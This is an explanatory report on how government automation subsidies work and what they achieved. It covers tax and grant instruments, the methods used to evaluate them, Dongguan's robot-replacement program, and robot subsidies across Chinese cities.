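# What government subsidies for automation achieved

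## How automation subsidies work and how their effects are measured

An automation subsidy is a government grant or tax break that makes it cheaper for firms to buy robots or other labour-saving equipment. Economists call this equipment automation capital. It includes industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and other machines that do tasks workers used to do. Over the past three decades, governments in China, Japan, South Korea, Finland, Italy and the United States have helped firms pay for it. Some of their programs target robots, while others are general tax rules that cover most machinery.

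Automation subsidies vary widely in size. Finnish authorities granted firms 758 million euros for new technology between 1994 and 2018, according to *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025). Italian firms earned about 27 billion euros in tax credits for digitally connected machines in four years, according to *Transition 4.0 Plan* (Bank of Italy and Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance, 2026). The effects of subsidies are harder to measure than their cost, because firms also buy machines without subsidies, and the firms that claim a subsidy are seldom typical of their industry.

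### Four ways to make a machine cheaper

The simplest subsidy is a grant, in which the state pays part of the price of a machine. Finland's grants covered 15 to 35 per cent of a machine's cost, and a typical grant was about 80,000 euros. The authorities reimbursed costs only after verifying them, so a firm had to pay the full price first.

A tax credit reduces a firm's tax bill by a set share of the purchase price. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on South Korea's cut to its automation tax credit, gives an example. A firm with taxable income of 400,000 owes 96,000 at a tax rate of 24 per cent. If it buys a machine for 100,000, a 5 per cent credit lowers the bill to 91,000 and a 3 per cent credit lowers it to 93,000. A firm that owes no tax gets nothing from the credit that year, but the Korean rules let it carry the unused amount forward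 for up to five years.

Tax law normally requires a firm to deduct the cost of a machine over several years, which is called depreciation. A firm that spends 100,000 might deduct 10,000 from its taxable profit in each of ten years, saving 2,400 a year at a 24 per cent tax rate. Accelerated depreciation lets the firm deduct the cost sooner, and the US version, bonus depreciation, lets it deduct a large part at once. The total deduction stays the same, but the firm gains by receiving the tax savings earlier. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, 2,400 received in a year's time is worth only 2,286 today. The present value of the savings is their total after discounting.

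Braun compares four tax rules for a machine costing 100,000, assuming a 24 per cent tax rate, a 5 per cent discount rate and that each year's saving arrives at the start of the year.

| Tax rule | Tax saved in year 1 | Tax saved in each of years 2 to 10 | Total | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-year depreciation | 2,400 | 2,400 | 24,000 | 19,459 |
| 40% bonus depreciation | 11,040 | 1,440 | 24,000 | 21,275 |
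| Ordinary depreciation plus a 3% credit | 5,400 | 2,400 | 27,000 | 22,459 |
| Ordinary depreciation plus a 5% credit | 7,400 | 2,400 | 29,000 | 24,459 |

In the bonus case the firm deducts 40,000 immediately plus a tenth of the remaining 60,000, which makes 46,000 in the first year and a tax saving of 11,040. Deducting earlier gains the firm only 1,816 in present value, less than it would get from a 3 per cent credit. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, however, the bonus is worth 3,111, slightly more than the credit, so it suits firms that are short of cash.

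From 2017 to 2019, Italy's hyper-depreciation rule let firms deduct 250 per cent of the cost of digitally connected machines, so it increased the total deduction rather than only changing its timing. Under the assumptions in the table, a firm would save 60,000 in tax instead of 24,000. The larger saving has a present value of about 48,650, equivalent to ordinary depreciation plus a 29 per cent tax credit.

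The remaining instrument is a cheap loan. A firm that borrows 100,000 from a state bank at 1 per cent instead of 5 per cent saves 4,000 in interest in the first year. This can matter a great deal to a financially constrained firm, one that cannot borrow or pay for investments it would otherwise find profitable. A firm that already borrows freely at 5 per cent may use the loan to replace existing debt, and its next machine will still cost 5 per cent to finance. *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2012), a study of British investment grants, therefore predicts that such loans will work only on constrained firms, whereas grants can also influence others.

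### From a lower price to an extra purchase

To link a subsidy to a purchase, economists calculate the cost of capital, which is roughly what a firm pays each year to have a machine in use. Criscuolo and colleagues use a standard version known as the Hall-Jorgenson formula. In its common form it is:

annual cost = price × (r + d) × (1 − s − A) / (1 − t)

Here r is the interest rate, d is the share of its value that the machine loses each year, and t is the tax rate. The grant or credit, s, and the present value of the tax saved through depreciation, A, are both shares of the price. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and the 100,000 machine loses 10 per cent of its value each year. Its annual cost is then about 15,900 with ordinary depreciation alone, 15,300 with a 3 per cent credit and 14,900 with a 5 per cent credit.

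A machine that would earn 15,200 in its first year and a tenth less in each year after that is worth buying with the 5 per cent credit but not with the 3 per cent credit. If it would earn 20,000 in its first year instead, it is worth buying under any of these rules, so the credit gives the buyer money without changing the decision. How much a credit increases purchases therefore depends on how many potential purchases are close to breaking even.

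The formula also suggests that firms that have trouble borrowing should respond more strongly, because they in effect face a higher interest rate. A 5 per cent credit takes about 990 off the annual cost of the machine at 5 per cent interest, and about 1,640 at 15 per cent. Criscuolo and colleagues found that the British grants created jobs only in small firms, which is consistent with this prediction. But young firms, which ought to have the most trouble borrowing, responded less than older ones. The researchers suspect instead that the grants failed to create jobs in large firms because these have many projects under way, and officials cannot easily tell which of them would go ahead regardless.

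Additional investment means purchases that would not have happened without the subsidy. The Bank of Italy and the Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance use a 40 per cent credit as their benchmark, which costs the state 40 euros on an eligible investment of 100 euros. If all 100 euros are additional, each euro of public money yields 2.50 euros of new investment. If only 50 euros are additional, the yield falls to 1.25 euros, and the state pays 0.80 euros for each extra euro invested. The break-even point is 40 euros of additional investment, which equals the cost of the credit. If 20 euros are additional, the state pays 2 euros for each extra euro invested, and if nothing is additional, the whole credit is a transfer to the firm's owners.

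The yield can also exceed 2.5 if a firm's eligible costs are above the law's ceiling or if it puts up a new building to house the subsidised machine. In these cases, the subsidy has led to investment that it did not pay for.

Officials who award grants can try to reject projects that need no help, as the British rules required, but they have to guess what the firm would have done without the grant. A firm that cuts jobs can claim that it would otherwise have cut more. An automatic tax credit avoids that guesswork but pays every eligible buyer, including those who had already decided to buy.

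### What a cheaper machine does to jobs

Automation affects employment in two opposing ways. Demand for workers falls when a machine takes over their tasks (the displacement effect) and rises when lower costs or better products help a firm sell more (the scale effect).

If a firm makes 1,000 parts a month with 100 workers, and a robot cuts the labour needed for each part by 20 per cent, the firm can make the same number of parts with 80 workers. To keep all 100, it has to sell 1,250 parts a month, a rise of 25 per cent. If sales grow by 10 per cent, the firm needs 88 workers, and if they grow by 40 per cent, it needs 112.

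How much a subsidy raises sales depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose machines account for 30 per cent of a firm's costs and a subsidy makes them 10 per cent cheaper to use. Total costs then fall by 3 per cent. If the firm cuts its price by the same percentage, and customers buy 2 per cent more for every 1 per cent off the price, output rises by 6 per cent, which on its own would raise employment by 6 per cent. But the firm also shifts some work from people to machines, and the elasticity of substitution measures how readily it does so. At an elasticity of 0.5, the shift removes 1.5 per cent of jobs, for a net gain of 4.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 3, it removes 9 per cent, for a net loss of 3 per cent. In the model that Criscuolo and colleagues use, which assumes perfect competition, a subsidy raises employment if and only if customers respond to prices more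 strongly than the firm substitutes machines for people.

Automation can add jobs at first and remove them as it proceeds. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023), a study of French manufacturers, models production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines perform. If customers buy 4 per cent more for each 1 per cent off the price, and a machine does a task at half the cost of a worker, the paper's equations imply that automation adds jobs until machines do about 52 per cent of the tasks. Beyond that point it removes jobs, because each additional task automated displaces a larger share of the remaining workers.

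Some machine purchases displace no workers. Hirvonen and colleagues distinguish automating existing work from expansion, where a firm buys a machine to sell something it could not make before. A subsidy program may pay for both, and the price cut does not in itself favour either.

Employment can also rise while the labour share falls, which is the part of value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) paid to workers. If a firm's value added grows from 10 million to 13 million while its wage bill grows from 6 million to 6.6 million, its labour share falls from 60 to 51 per cent, even though the wage bill has risen by a tenth.

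### Why output per worker can mislead

Labour productivity is output or value added per worker. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to all inputs combined, so it does not rise merely because a firm has more machines. The two can diverge after a subsidy, as the Italian evaluators found in several groups of smaller firms.

Suppose each worker produces 60,000 of value added a year and a subsidised firm gives each one 20 per cent more machinery. If machinery has a weight of 0.3 in production, a typical textbook value, value added per worker should rise by 5.6 per cent, to about 63,400, even if the firm runs no better and TFP is unchanged. If value added per worker rose to 66,000 instead, the extra machinery would leave roughly 4 per cent unexplained, and that remainder would be TFP growth. The distinction matters for public money because a firm can raise output per worker by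 buying more equipment, even when the equipment isn't worth its cost.

Even TFP can be misleading, because evaluators usually observe a firm's revenue and not the number of parts it ships. A firm that raises its prices can therefore look more efficient than it is.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Every effect described so far is the difference between what subsidized firms did and what they would have done without the subsidy. Researchers cannot observe what those firms would have done. Firms that bought no machines are usually a poor comparison, because firms that buy machines were often already growing.

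Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied 57,110 French manufacturers, of which 859 imported a robot at least once between 1994 and 2013. Sales and employment at these 859 firms had grown faster than at others in the same industry for five years before the first robot arrived. A firm that wins a large order may hire people and buy a robot in response, so robots and jobs can rise together without the robot causing the hiring. In a simple comparison, employment at robot importers rose about 11 per cent relative to other firms after adoption. When the researchers separated firms' exposure to automation from changes in demand, they found that employment fell. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) also found, in *Robots and Firms*, that Spanish firms that went on to adopt robots were already performing better than others.

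The most common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in subsidised firms or places with the change in similar unsubsidised ones. If subsidised firms grow from 100 to 120 workers on average while the comparison firms grow from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 10 workers, whereas a before-and-after count would give 20. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the subsidy. If the subsidised firms had been adding 5 more workers than the others in every earlier period, half of the estimate reflects that existing trend. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved together before the subsidy, though this cannot rule out a shock that affects one group when the subsidy begins. Braun uses two comparisons for South Korea, one between firms that lost part of their credit and small firms that kept it, and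 one between Korean and Japanese industries. A slump in only one of the two countries would bias the second comparison.

A subsidy can also affect the comparison firms. If they lose customers to subsidised competitors, they shrink, and difference-in-differences counts their losses as a further benefit of the program.

The synthetic control method chooses the comparison more carefully, by averaging unsubsidised firms to match a subsidised one. Suppose a subsidised firm invested 4, 5 and 6 per cent of its assets in the three years before a program began. No single unsubsidised firm matches this, but one invested 2, 3 and 4 per cent and another 6, 7 and 8 per cent, so their average matches exactly. The Bank of Italy and the Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance apply this method to thousands of firms at once and then run a difference-in-differences on the matched data. They needed it because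 Italy's credit was open to every eligible firm, so there was no excluded group to compare with.

Matching makes firms comparable only on the measures the researchers chose. The Italian team matched firms on investment, but employment in some groups had followed different paths before the program, so the team did not report those estimates. The method also requires records for every year, which excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. It also cannot account for improvements in a firm's business after the program starts. A firm whose sales suddenly rise is more likely to claim the credit and more likely to hire, and the estimate will count that hiring as an effect of the credit.

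Comparing grant winners with losing applicants better accounts for firms' intentions to invest. Finnish firms that were refused a machinery grant had wanted to buy a machine just as the winners had, and nearly all had passed an informal screening meant to stop hopeless applications. Officials rejected about 15 per cent of formal applications. Some of their reasons, such as an exhausted regional budget or a missed deadline, had little to do with a firm's prospects, but others, such as financial trouble, clearly did. A firm in financial trouble would probably have grown slowly even with a grant, so comparing winners with such firms makes the program look more effective than it was. Hirvonen and colleagues addressed this by training a machine-learning model on the officials' written evaluations to estimate each firm's chance of winning, then adjusting for that chance. This method can only correct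 for what the officials wrote down. The result also applies to firms already close to investing, and may not hold for firms that never considered applying.

An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation in adoption, such as a regional subsidy rate, that helps researchers separate cause from correlation. For example, the British grants paid up to 35 per cent of the cost of investment projects in poor areas, and European Union rules determined which areas qualified. When the EU revised its criteria in 2000, the maximum rate changed in 4,048 of Britain's 10,737 wards (small electoral districts). Some of these changes reflected the areas' own decline, which would have affected jobs in any case. So Criscuolo and colleagues isolated the changes caused by the new criteria by applying the old and new criteria to the same local characteristics, all from 1991 or earlier.

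Here the bias ran in the opposite direction from the French robot case, because the money had gone to struggling places and plants, which hid part of its effect. In a simple comparison over time, a subsidy rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 1.7 per cent less unemployment; with the instrument, the figure was 3.2 per cent. In the final version of the study, *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) estimated that each ten points of subsidy raised manufacturing employment by 10 per cent, with no gain in TFP.

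An instrument is invalid if it affects the outcome other than through the subsidy. In the British case, EU money for roads and bridges was an obvious concern, because the map of areas eligible for it changed in the same year. The researchers dropped the 561 wards where that eligibility had changed, and the results held.

### Cost per job, and the rest of the economy

Cost per job is public money spent divided by the jobs that exist because of it. Estimating both numbers takes judgement. In their 2016 revision, Criscuolo and colleagues multiplied the estimated effect (0.713) by the average maximum subsidy rate (23.8 per cent) and by the 1.04 million manufacturing workers in eligible areas, which gives about 176,000 jobs. The grants cost £164 million a year. Adding 17 per cent for administration, then 50 per cent of the new total for the economic damage done by raising taxes, brings this to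 £288 million, or £1,636 per job (about $2,500).

The same calculation gives £6,885 if it uses the estimate from the simple comparison instead of the one from the instrument. Criscuolo and colleagues reported $6,300 in the 2012 version of the paper. None of these differences comes from how much the government spent.

The Italian credit cost between 109,000 and 270,000 euros per job, about a hundred times the figure for the British grants, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The British calculation divides one year's spending by all the jobs the grants sustained that year, whereas the Italian one divides four years of credits by the jobs added. Cost per job also leaves out savings on unemployment benefit and does not account for how long each job lasts.

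Most evaluations measure firms that received subsidies, but those firms' gains may come partly at the expense of others. *Robots and firms*, a VoxEU article by Koch and colleagues, reports that Spanish firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforce by more than half over the next 18 years, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than a fifth. It attributes part of that decline to competition from the robot users. A study of the adopters alone would have missed the decline at other firms.

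Criscuolo and colleagues looked for such losses by repeating their analysis for whole commuting areas, where the effect should have been smaller if the grants had merely moved jobs from one ward to the next. It was larger, at 11 per cent for each ten points of subsidy, against about 8 per cent for single wards in the same version of the paper. This suggests that the grants did not simply take jobs from neighbouring wards. But What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, points out that firms had to show that they sold mainly to national or international markets. This rule protected local rivals, so any firms that lost business were probably too far away for the test to detect. The researchers accept that displacement elsewhere in Britain is possible, though they expect it to be strongest nearby.

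The British grants amounted to 0.065 per cent of national investment, too little to affect wages or machinery prices across the country. A much larger program could raise both, but comparing subsidised with unsubsidised firms would not reveal the increases, because both groups would face them.

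## Dongguan's program for replacing workers with machines

In September 2014, officials in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, began paying firms that could show they needed fewer workers. They called the policy "replacing humans with machines" (*jiqi huanren*). The British government, by contrast, paid its grants to create jobs. The evidence on Dongguan's results comes mainly from official counts, factory visits and surveys, which do not compare subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones.

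### Why the city paid for machines

Dongguan produces a fifth of the world's smartphones and a tenth of its shoes, according to Xinhua's *The world's factory replaces men with machines* (2017). Most of its factory workers are migrants from poorer parts of China. After the New Year holiday of 2010, the city's employers were short of more than a million workers, according to Huang and Sharif's *From 'Labour Dividend' to 'Robot Dividend'* (2017). Export orders had weakened since the financial crisis of 2008, and the average salary rose from 16,108 yuan a year in 2010 to 41,285 in 2015.

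Huang Yu, an anthropologist, and Naubahar Sharif, a social scientist, doubt that workers were scarce. The number of migrant workers in China rose from 253 million to 274 million between 2011 and 2014. They think strikes and better incomes in the countryside had allowed migrants to hold out for higher pay. Either way, employers could save money by automating. A factory worker cost more than 50,000 yuan a year, including social security, and the average industrial robot cost less than 100,000. A robot that replaced one worker paid for itself in about two years.

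Dongguan set aside 200 million yuan (about $30 million) a year. The *Action Plan for Promoting "Machines Replacing Humans"* (Dongguan government office, 2014) set targets of 1,000 to 1,500 projects by 2016 and a rise in labour productivity at larger industrial firms from 80,000 yuan per worker to more than 110,000. The plan covered larger manufacturers in industries with repetitive, heavy or dangerous work, such as electronics, clothing, furniture and shoes.

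To qualify, firms had to show that the project reduced their workforce, raised productivity, improved quality and made work safer. The city then paid 10 to 15 per cent of the equipment's cost. The rate for machines made in Dongguan was 15 per cent, according to Song and Shen's *The Current Situation, Problems and Path Selection of "Machine Replacing People"* (2018). Firms could also get help with loan interest or lease payments. The main award came after the purchase, as in Finland, so it did little for small firms that lacked the cash or collateral to buy the machine.

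Firms declared 881 projects in 2015, worth 7 billion yuan in total. A 10 per cent grant on all of them would have cost 700 million yuan, three and a half times the annual fund. Unless the city spent far more than planned, many firms must have received less than 10 per cent, or nothing.

The subsidy probably changed few firms' decisions to automate. It cut the price of a 100,000-yuan robot to between 85,000 and 90,000 yuan, which shortened the payback period from 24 months to between 20 and 22. *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"* (Sharif and Huang, 2019) concluded from interviews that the money played only a minor role and that competition was the main reason firms automated. *Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun, 2025), a study of factories in 19 Guangdong cities, reported similar answers. A manager at a multinational said that the company "would have automated anyway", and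 the owner of a machinery firm had not applied because of the paperwork. Managers may underrate a subsidy's influence on them, and interviews cannot measure how much extra investment it caused. But the answers are consistent with most of the money going to firms that had already decided to buy.

### What the official figures count

Xinhua reported that by January 2017 the city had funded nearly 2,700 projects, which had introduced 76,000 machines, raised productivity 2.5-fold and freed 200,000 line workers. Huang's *Replacing Humans with Machines* gives the exact number of projects as 2,698. These figures imply that about 74 workers were freed per project, or 2.6 per machine.

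These figures come from the city. Xinhua names no source for them, but Huang attributes the workforce figure to official data, and *Made in China, by robots*, Chua's report for the state broadcaster CGTN, attributes a similar count of subsidised firms to the city government. Under the action plan, town governments collected the project statistics and sent them to the city, which considered the towns' results when it appraised their industrial investment. This gave local officials a reason to report large job cuts. Firms also had to promise job cuts to get the money.

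Part of the total may consist of forecasts. In March 2016 the chief economist of the bureau that ran the program told China Daily (2016) that applicants' workforces were expected to shrink by more than 71,000. Huang and Sharif report almost the same number, 71,253, as the reduction that 1,262 subsidised projects had already achieved. Song and Shen write that machines would replace the 46,600 workers attached to the 2015 projects once the projects were complete. They also warn that the agencies firms hired to prepare their applications might falsify the paperwork. If officials added up the numbers on application forms, the 200,000 is the total reduction that firms promised.

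Even an exact count would not measure the program's effect, because it has no comparison group. Wages were rising and recruits were hard to find, so many factories would have automated, or shrunk, without public money. If similar unsubsidised firms had shed 60 workers each over the same period, the program's effect would be a reduction of 14 workers per project, or about 38,000 in all. The count also omits any technicians the firms hired, any jobs they added as sales grew and any jobs their competitors lost.

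The productivity figure, a 2.5-fold rise, needs similar care. In early 2016 the bureau reported a gain of 65 per cent, and the *Main Indicators of the 2017 Economic and Social Development Plan* (Dongguan government) set a target of only about 8 per cent growth in labour productivity across the city's larger industrial firms. A 2.5-fold rise is plausible on an automated line, where it would mean that 8 workers make what 20 used to make. But this is labour productivity, so it does not show whether the machines were worth their cost.

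### From the production line to the whole firm

Huang and Sharif did their fieldwork between September 2015 and January 2016, in eight factories that used robots and four firms that supplied them. The city had subsidised four of the eight factories. Four of the eight factories had employment records from before and after automation, and the workforce on their automated lines had fallen by 67 to 85 per cent. Sharif and Huang's *Upgrading the Workshop of the World* (2017) reports that one line went from 20 workers to 3. A line for bicycle helmets went from 40 to 10. In a plastics workshop, each worker had tended one moulding machine, but could tend five after robotic arms began taking out the finished parts.

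Huang also cites a survey of 299 Guangdong manufacturers that had upgraded their technology. On average, each had shed 96 employees, or 9.58 per cent of its workforce. The survey is better evidence of the typical change in a firm's total employment than four factories or cuts on a single line.

The two results are compatible. The survey figures imply an average firm of about 1,000 workers. If automation removed three-quarters of the workers on the lines it reached, a firm that lost 96 workers had employed 128 on those lines, or 13 per cent of its workforce. The other 870 or so worked on lines the firm had not automated, or in warehouses, maintenance and offices.

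In one workshop in Dongguan, 60 robot arms and 30 staff replaced 650 workers who had polished phone cases, and the owner, Everwin Precision Technology, planned to use 1,000 arms to automate 80 per cent of its manufacturing by 2017, according to China Daily's *Dongguan emerges robotics trailblazer* (2016). The main weakness of both the survey and the city's tally is that they include no similar firms that did not upgrade, so they cannot separate the effect of machines from that of a fall in orders.

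### Fewer jobs without mass layoffs

Dongguan's vice mayor said in 2016 that only about 20 per cent of the manufacturers that had automated had laid people off. In Wu and Sun's survey of more than 600 firms, 87 per cent reported no layoffs from automation. That figure may make layoffs look rarer than they were among firms that automated, since only 43 per cent of those surveyed had acquired automation technology. If the 87 per cent includes all the firms that had not, then about 30 per cent of the firms that had automated laid people off as a result.

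Employers rarely needed to dismiss anyone because so many workers quit. The manager of one helmet manufacturer told Huang and Sharif that it had cut its plastics department from 240 workers to 120 without asking anyone to leave. Turnover at the factory was 100 per cent a year in 2015. At that rate, a department of 240 would lose about 20 people a month, and a hiring freeze would halve it in about six months.

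Cutting overtime had a similar effect. The minimum wage in Dongguan was 1,510 yuan a month, while manufacturing workers earned 4,062 on average, and overtime made up most of the difference. An employer who stopped offering overtime could expect workers to resign, and so avoid paying them severance of one month's salary for each year of service.

Other workers moved to new tasks. The 17 who left the line that shrank from 20 workers to 3, for example, went into quality control. Some firms expanded and kept their surplus workers, an example of the scale effect, but Huang notes that this depended on the firm's place in the supply chain. Carmakers could raise output more easily than their suppliers.

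When firms shrink through hiring freezes, the people who lose out are those who would otherwise have been hired. Counts of layoffs and surveys of current employees don't include them. Data on whole cities can capture these losses, and the economist Osea Giuntella and co-authors found lower employment and wages in Chinese cities with more exposure to robots.

### Skills, training and pay

At the helmet factory, workers needed six months to learn to cut ventilation holes by hand and three days to learn to run the robot that cuts them. A manual cutter, paid by the piece, finished 15 pieces an hour and earned about 5,000 yuan a month, while a robot operator, paid by time, finished 40 an hour and earned about 4,000 yuan a month. If both worked the same hours, the labour cost of each piece fell by 70 per cent.

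Skilled workers had the most to lose from automation. The owner of a Dongguan door factory installed a semi-automatic veneer press in 2011, before the subsidies began. Veterans' pay rose from about 6,000 yuan to more than 8,000 in the first month, and the owner then hired younger workers at 3,000. The veterans struck for about two hours but returned when the owner threatened to let them go, and each had to pay a 100-yuan fine. Welders at a unionised car-seat factory in Guangzhou did somewhat better. After more than a year of bargaining, those who became robot operators kept 120 yuan of their 350-yuan skill allowance.

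Only one of the eight Dongguan manufacturers that Huang studied, a maker of high-precision metal parts, invested in training. Most employers saw little point in it because workers left so often. Some displaced workers could in principle pay for their own courses. In *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?* (2018), Huang describes a commercial school in Dongguan that charged 6,000 yuan for a basic robotics course, well over a month's pay for a typical factory worker. Most of its students already knew electrical work or machine maintenance.

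The city's plan supported technical colleges and automation courses, but its subsidies went to firms, not to the workers those firms displaced. Workers who heard about the policy from Huang asked why. A city official explained that people petitioned the government about unpaid wages and bosses who had run away, but he had never heard of a petition about being replaced by machines. Most of the workers were also migrants, whom local governments did not regard as permanent residents and took little responsibility for.

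### What workers thought

Few workers objected to the machines themselves. Wu and Sun surveyed about 2,400 production workers, and 36 per cent said that their department had introduced robots. Those who had experienced automation mostly viewed it favourably.

| Effect of automation reported by workers | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Work environment | 45% | 4% |
| Risk of injury | 54% | 7% |
| Physical effort | 63% | 5% |
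| Pay | 28% | 7% |

Only 2 per cent of all respondents said that technological change had cost them their job or moved them to another position in the past two years. But the survey covered only people who still had factory jobs, so it missed anyone who had left factory work for good. Wu and Sun acknowledge this, but argue that the labour shortage made lasting unemployment unlikely. The sample was not random, and a government bureau distributed the questionnaires. Wu and Sun think the bureau would, if anything, have wanted to exaggerate the harm to workers.

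Workers were satisfied with the machines, but about 47 per cent thought their own job could be automated within five to ten years. Local residents worried more than migrants, even though locals had better legal protection. China's household registration system (*hukou*) ties schooling, welfare and other public services to a person's official home, so migrants had less to lose from leaving a factory, and many had land to return to. Registration status made only a modest difference to how much workers worried, about as much as one more level of education. Workers' beliefs about their chances of finding a comparable job accounted for about 30 per cent of that difference.

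### Guangdong's automation drive in 2025 and 2026

In 2015 the central government launched "Made in China 2025", a plan to move the country into higher-value manufacturing, partly through automation. A local official told Wu and Sun that officials now say "intelligent manufacturing" instead, because the plan had drawn too much negative attention from the United States and Europe. Local subsidies for automation continue in broader form. Dongguan's industry bureau has drafted *Measures for Managing the Special Fund for New-Type Manufacturing Upgrades*, which combine city money with central funds under a national pilot that the ministry approved in 2025. Guangzhou's bureau, in its *Notice on 2026 Provincial and City Funds for Technical Upgrading*, offers manufacturers awards for equipment and subsidies for loan interest, insurance or leasing.

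Guangdong's output of industrial robots rose from 44,700 in 2019 to 246,800 in 2025, according to Sixth Tone's *In China's Factory Belt, Workers Race to Survive the Robot Era*. An engineer in Foshan, another industrial city in the province, said a production line's workforce always shrinks by about 15 per cent after his company installs robots. That is far less than the cuts Huang and Sharif recorded, perhaps because many lines had already lost most of their manual jobs.

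The province has also begun to spend more on workers. It has pledged 5 billion yuan over three years to retrain 3 million of them, or about 1,700 yuan each. That is less than a third of what the basic robotics course in Dongguan cost a decade ago. Some of the money still goes to employers, who receive a subsidy when their staff earn a robotics certificate. Teachers in Foshan told Sixth Tone that small firms rarely send anyone, because each worker usually runs a station alone and production stops when one is in class.

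## Robot subsidies across Chinese cities

Dongguan was one of the early cities to subsidise robots. In 2014 only two Chinese cities subsidised firms that bought or leased them, but by 2023 about a third of cities did, 93 in all, according to *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (2024) by Runhong Ma, an economist at the London School of Economics. Because cities started in different years and most never started, economists can compare cities that paid subsidies with cities that did not, which the Dongguan evidence does not allow. Ma found that large manufacturers grew in the cities that paid subsidies, while fewer new manufacturers opened there.

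### A national plan that cities carried out

Most of these subsidies came after 2015, when the central government launched Made in China 2025. The plan favoured ten sectors, one of which was robots and advanced machine tools. By 2020, China was to produce 100,000 industrial robots a year and have 150 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019, *The Rise of Robots in China*).

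China passed both targets. Its factories made 131,000 robots in 2017, though Chinese-owned firms made only 37,800 of them, and density rose from 49 robots per 10,000 workers in 2015 to 246 in 2020. A 2021 plan aimed for 500 by 2025. But robot use was already growing quickly before most cities subsidised it. Firms installed about 15,000 robots in 2010 and 69,000 in 2015, and real wages in manufacturing rose by almost 10 per cent a year between 2005 and 2016. Many factories would have bought robots anyway, so meeting the targets does not show that the subsidies worked.

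According to *The Future of Labor* (Cheng, Drozd and colleagues, 2021), Beijing left the details of the plan to local governments partly to find out which policies worked best, and by October 2016 at least 70 provinces, cities and counties had published their own versions. Officials later played the plan down, but Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that its aims continued in other policies.

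Ma searched a Peking University database of laws for city documents that mentioned robots, automation or smart equipment, set out a concrete payment scheme and called the payment a subsidy. The search found 244 policies issued between 2014 and 2023, which typically covered 5 to 30 per cent of the cost of buying or leasing a robot. The average was 17.5 per cent, or $7,000 on a $40,000 machine, so Dongguan's 10 to 15 per cent was relatively low.

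About 85 per cent of the policies set no conditions on a firm's size or qualifications, and only 6 per cent reserved the money for firms that officials had chosen. Cities were much stricter about where the robots came from. Some 43 per cent of the policies covered only robots from local makers, and another 28 per cent paid more for them, so a factory that needed a robot from another province or country often got less money or none.

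Few manufacturers received robot subsidies in the early years. Cheng, Jia and colleagues analysed a 2016 survey of 1,115 firms in Guangdong and Hubei, an inland province. Only 8.6 per cent used robots, and 15 per cent of those, or about 14 firms, had received a robot subsidy. Firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots than otherwise similar firms, yet they spent no more on machinery in general. Political connections may have given these executives better access to subsidies, or the executives may have been keener to follow government policy. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. State-owned firms were no more likely than private ones to use robots.

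### What happened after a city started paying

Ma compares 63 cities that had introduced a subsidy by 2020 with 219 that had not. The subsidizing cities filed seven times as many robotics patents on average, and their large manufacturers employed four times as many people. Cities with more tax revenue and more large factories were also more likely to introduce a subsidy. A simple difference-in-differences estimate of the subsidy's effect could therefore include growth that would have happened anyway.

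Ma combines difference-in-differences with a synthetic control, here a weighted average of the cities that never paid subsidies. The method also gives more weight to the earlier years that most resemble the later ones. Ma estimates the effect separately for each group of cities that began paying in the same year, then averages the estimates.

| Outcome in cities with a robot subsidy | Estimated change |
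|---|---|
| Robotics patent applications | +13.6% |
| New robot makers | +29.5% |
| New manufacturers of all kinds | −14.0% |
| Number of large industrial firms | No clear change |
| Total assets of large industrial firms | +6.4% |
| Revenue of large industrial firms | +7.8% |
| Employment at large industrial firms | +5.8% |

Large industrial firms here are those with annual revenue above 20 million yuan (about $3 million), roughly the top 10 to 20 per cent. The employment estimate covers all such firms in a city, whether or not they received a subsidy, so jobs that moved from one large firm to another in the same city cancel out. It leaves out smaller manufacturers, and Ma does not estimate total manufacturing employment. Revenue per worker at the large firms rose by only about 2 per cent.

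Ma has no direct city-level data on robot use. Since most of the subsidies favoured local robots, Ma reasons that extra demand should bring local robot makers more business, and so lead to more patents and new firms. Applications for patents of all kinds did not rise significantly, so the increase in patents was specific to robotics. But a city that pays robot buyers may also pay robot makers, which could explain the increase too. Cheng, Jia and colleagues cite a report that subsidies supplied 40 per cent of the net profits of four listed robotics companies in 2016. A firm might also register in a city just so that its robots count as local. Ma's results are good evidence that the robot industry grew where subsidies began, but weaker evidence that the subsidies led factories to buy more robots.

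The number of new manufacturers fell most in the industries that use the most robots, by 28 per cent in cars, 36 per cent in electrical goods and 37 per cent in electronics. This fits Ma's explanation that robots strengthened big firms and put off newcomers. But the number of new service firms also fell by about 7 per cent, although this estimate is not statistically significant. Part of the drop in manufacturing may therefore reflect something else that made it harder to start a business in these cities, such as rising wages or rents. Ma also estimates that the decline in new manufacturers reached about 70 per cent after five years, which is a very large effect for a discount on one kind of machine. Because the data end in 2019, this estimate can only come from the two cities that began paying subsidies in 2014.

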